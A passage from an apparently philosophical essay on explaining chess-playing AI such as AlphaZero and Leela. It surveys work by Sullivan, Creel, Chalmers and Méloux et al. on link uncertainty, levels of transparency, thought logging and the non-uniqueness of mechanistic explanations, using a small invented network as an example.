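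Physicists know when the gas law fails, and have a more accurate equation for some of those conditions. Nobody has established similar limits for explanations of AlphaZero, which weakens the comparison with physics. Fleisher acknowledges that even for ordinary classifiers, explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered. He replies that the field is new and that people should judge its models as they judge other scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise holds that people can reach justified understanding even when complete and entirely true explanations are unavailable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to distinguish useful idealizations from deceptive explanations. So the remaining disagreement with Rudin is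 partly about how often current methods succeed.

### Understanding chess instead of the program

In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan considers people who want to learn about the world from a model and don't much care how the model works. The argument has four steps.

1. Two programs can give the same results by different processes, and people who use the results often don't need to know which process produced them.
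2. A model helps people to understand something in the world if evidence connects what the model picks out with what actually happens.
3. People can often gather that evidence without seeing inside the model.
4. So an opaque model can provide understanding, and the main obstacle is missing evidence about the connection, which she calls "link uncertainty".

Her example for the first step is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7, which is 5,040. One program keeps a running product, while another postpones every multiplication until it has counted down to 1. A climate scientist who needs the number can ignore the difference.

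For the second, she uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin occupy a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbors are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. But the model explains segregation in a real city only if people there have such preferences and move because of them, and we can't find that out by reading the model's code more closely.

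On this approach, the commentator's remark becomes a claim about chess, that pushing the pawn to h6 is strong because it traps Black's king. Players can check this by giving the king an extra escape square, playing on from there and seeing whether White's advantage disappears. The link is much easier to test than in medicine, because the rules of chess are known exactly and players can repeat a position as often as they like. Sullivan could accept the remark as an explanation of why the move is good, whatever made AlphaZero choose it and whether or not it "wants" anything.

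Some philosophers reply that this works only for a weak sense of understanding. Players learn from AlphaZero that the push is strong, but the commentator supplies the reason. If the network chooses the move because of something no player has thought of, players won't know that reason until somebody examines the network's internals or discovers it independently.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions Sullivan's comparison between learned models and simple models like Schelling's, and treats learned models as phenomenological. A phenomenological model describes how observed quantities vary together without representing what produces them, like a tide table compiled from past tides. If AlphaZero's network is such a model, its high value for the pawn push is a good forecast of the result but not even a possible explanation of it. Players would then have to find the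 explanation by analyzing the position. This fits fairly well with how players learn from engines, though the look-ahead studies suggest that at least one chess network represents some of the moves that decide a game.

### Algorithm, code and run

Even people who want to know about the program may want different kinds of knowledge. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds and argues that a person can have any one without the others.

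- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output. For AlphaZero, the rules of the search are public, but nobody can state the rules that the network learned.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. An engineer who can read every line may still not understand how the parts work together.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

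Explaining a single move often requires the last of these. In the example with moves A and B, the same program with the same network played A after 30 visits and B after 40, so a person who knew the algorithm perfectly would still need the number of visits to explain the move. Deep Blue's aimless rook move came from a glitch, which a description of its intended algorithm would not reveal. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can corrupt stored data even when the program is correct.

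Creel counts LIME as a partial success. LIME might show a doctor that sneezing and a headache led to a diagnosis of flu. This reveals part of the algorithm for one decision, although the diagnostic system never computes the equation that LIME fits. A trace of every step would be more accurate but useless to the doctor. By the same reasoning, Creel could accept the commentator's remark as partial knowledge of the algorithm if the king's position was among the facts that decided the move. She would not expect the remark to help an engineer who suspected a fault in the search.

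### Which process an explanation should match

Creel's division draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information processing at three levels: what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the hardware that carries the algorithm out. These three statements could all be true of the same pawn move: "the push received the most visits", "the network's last layers raised its probability" and "the chip multiplied these numbers". So anyone who demands that an explanation match the internal process also has to say at which level.

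This weakens Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, because a high-level explanation can leave out nearly all the lower-level detail and still be true. But some high-level descriptions are false. For example, "It multiplies the numbers from 1 to 7" is true of both of Sullivan's programs, but "It keeps a running product" is false of the one that postpones its multiplications, even though that program also returns 5,040.

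"It wants to trap the king" describes a machine in the terms people ordinarily use for each other. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in these terms, using their mechanisms as well as their behavior. He calls the approach propositional because it deals with attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the king can't escape, wanting it not to escape, or being 80 percent confident that it won't. A central challenge is thought logging, his term for building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time.

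A log like this would contain more than a probe can provide. Suppose a probe of AlphaZero's activations after the pawn push shows high danger to Black's king. The danger might be on the current board, three moves away, or in a line that Black can avoid. The look-ahead studies found that Leela's network encodes and uses the square of a later move, but did not establish whether it expects that move or merely considers it. Chalmers examines probes, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning as possible methods for producing such a log, together with philosophical theories of what gives inner states their content.

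Dennett would probably doubt that there is always one correct log, because he thinks different sets of beliefs can predict the same behavior about equally well. Someone who agrees with Fodor might hope to settle the matter by looking at the mechanism, but researchers' tests of mechanisms can also leave more than one answer possible.

### Different mechanisms that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested two common strategies for explaining networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In the first, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces its behavior on its own, then interpret that part. In the second, researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for activations that behave like its steps under intervention. Neither strategy gave a unique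 explanation. With the first, several parts could reproduce the same behavior, and even a single part could be interpreted in several ways. With the second, researchers could match several algorithms to the same network, or match the same algorithm to different sets of activations.

A small invented network shows how this can happen. It recommends a pawn attack when the two kings have castled on opposite sides, using four units that are each 1 or 0:

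- u₁ is 1 if at least one king is on the king's side.
- u₂ is 1 if both are.
- u₃ is 1 if only White's king is.
- u₄ is 1 if only Black's king is.

The network adds u₁ − u₂ + u₃ + u₄ and recommends an attack if the total is above 0.5.

| White's king | Black's king | u₁ − u₂ | u₃ + u₄ | Total | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's side | King's side | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| King's side | Queen's side | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
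| Queen's side | King's side | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Queen's side | Queen's side | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If a researcher switches off u₃ and u₄, the network still gives the right answer in all four cases, so it seems to compute whether exactly one king is on the king's side. If the researcher switches off u₁ and u₂ instead, the answers are also all correct, and the network seems to detect two separate patterns. Both descriptions pass the test, but they can't both be complete accounts of the procedure.

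One reply is that stricter tests would help. Starting with all four units running, switching off u₂ makes the network recommend an attack when both kings are on the king's side, so it can't be using only the second pair. Switching off u₁ instead doesn't stop it from recommending attacks when it should, so it can't be using only the first pair. It runs both procedures and adds the results. But researchers can't try every combination in a network with millions of connections, and Leela does seem to contain some duplication of this kind, since attention heads in neighboring layers partly do the same job.

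Stricter tests can't remove every ambiguity. A researcher could describe u₁ either as checking that at least one king is on the king's side or as checking that the kings aren't both on the queen's side. When both players have castled, these descriptions are true in exactly the same positions, so no intervention could distinguish them. The choice doesn't matter for most purposes, but it would for Chalmers's log, because believing one of these propositions isn't obviously the same as believing the other.

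Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. It may be enough that people can use it to predict and control the network. If so, two incompatible descriptions could both be acceptable, as long as nobody presents either as the only procedure. Anyone who thinks understanding requires identifying the one true mechanism will need stricter criteria than researchers currently use.

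### What different purposes require

Much of the disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. The four claims one can make in describing a strategy are not equally useful for every purpose.

| Purpose | Question about the pawn push | What the explanation has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Will AlphaZero push the pawn in similar positions? | The description fits the play, including in new positions |
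| Learning chess | Does the pawn trap the king, and is that why the push is strong? | Something true about the position, which a decodable concept may help to find |
| Trust | Will the program still judge the king's safety well in unusual positions? | The program uses the concept, and does so in a wide range of positions |
| Finding faults | Why did it push the pawn when the push loses? | The procedure, at least around the faulty step |

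An opponent preparing for a match needs only the first row. If AlphaZero pushes the pawn in nine games out of ten, the opponent can prepare for that whether or not the program represents kings.

A chess student needs the reason given for a move to be true of chess, and it can be true even if the program didn't use it. A concept can therefore help students even if researchers have only decoded it from a network's activations and haven't shown that the network uses it. For example, software that reads threats from the activations could point out one the student missed, even if the network chose its move for another reason.

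Trust is more demanding because it concerns positions that nobody has tried. Evidence that a program uses a concept supports trust better than a record of good moves does, since it gives some reason to expect similar behavior elsewhere. But the network might use king safety in most positions and fail to in a few. How much of this uncertainty people can accept depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that greater risks require both more transparency and more checking of the model against the world. A bad opening suggestion can lose a player a game, but a medical system can endanger patients if it has learned that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to recover well. As Zerilli notes, the likely reason they recover is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, so the system could be accurate about past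 patients but dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment.

Even defenders of simple explanations ask for more detail when the goal is to find faults. Zerilli says that repairing a malfunction may require detailed knowledge of how the system works, and Rudin warns that an engineer with an opaque model and a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot. But the engineer doesn't always need to know the whole procedure. Sandmann and colleagues used steering to recover most of Leela's overridden solutions without precisely describing the preference they were steering against. A fuller account might have let them predict which other puzzles the steering would cause Leela to get wrong.
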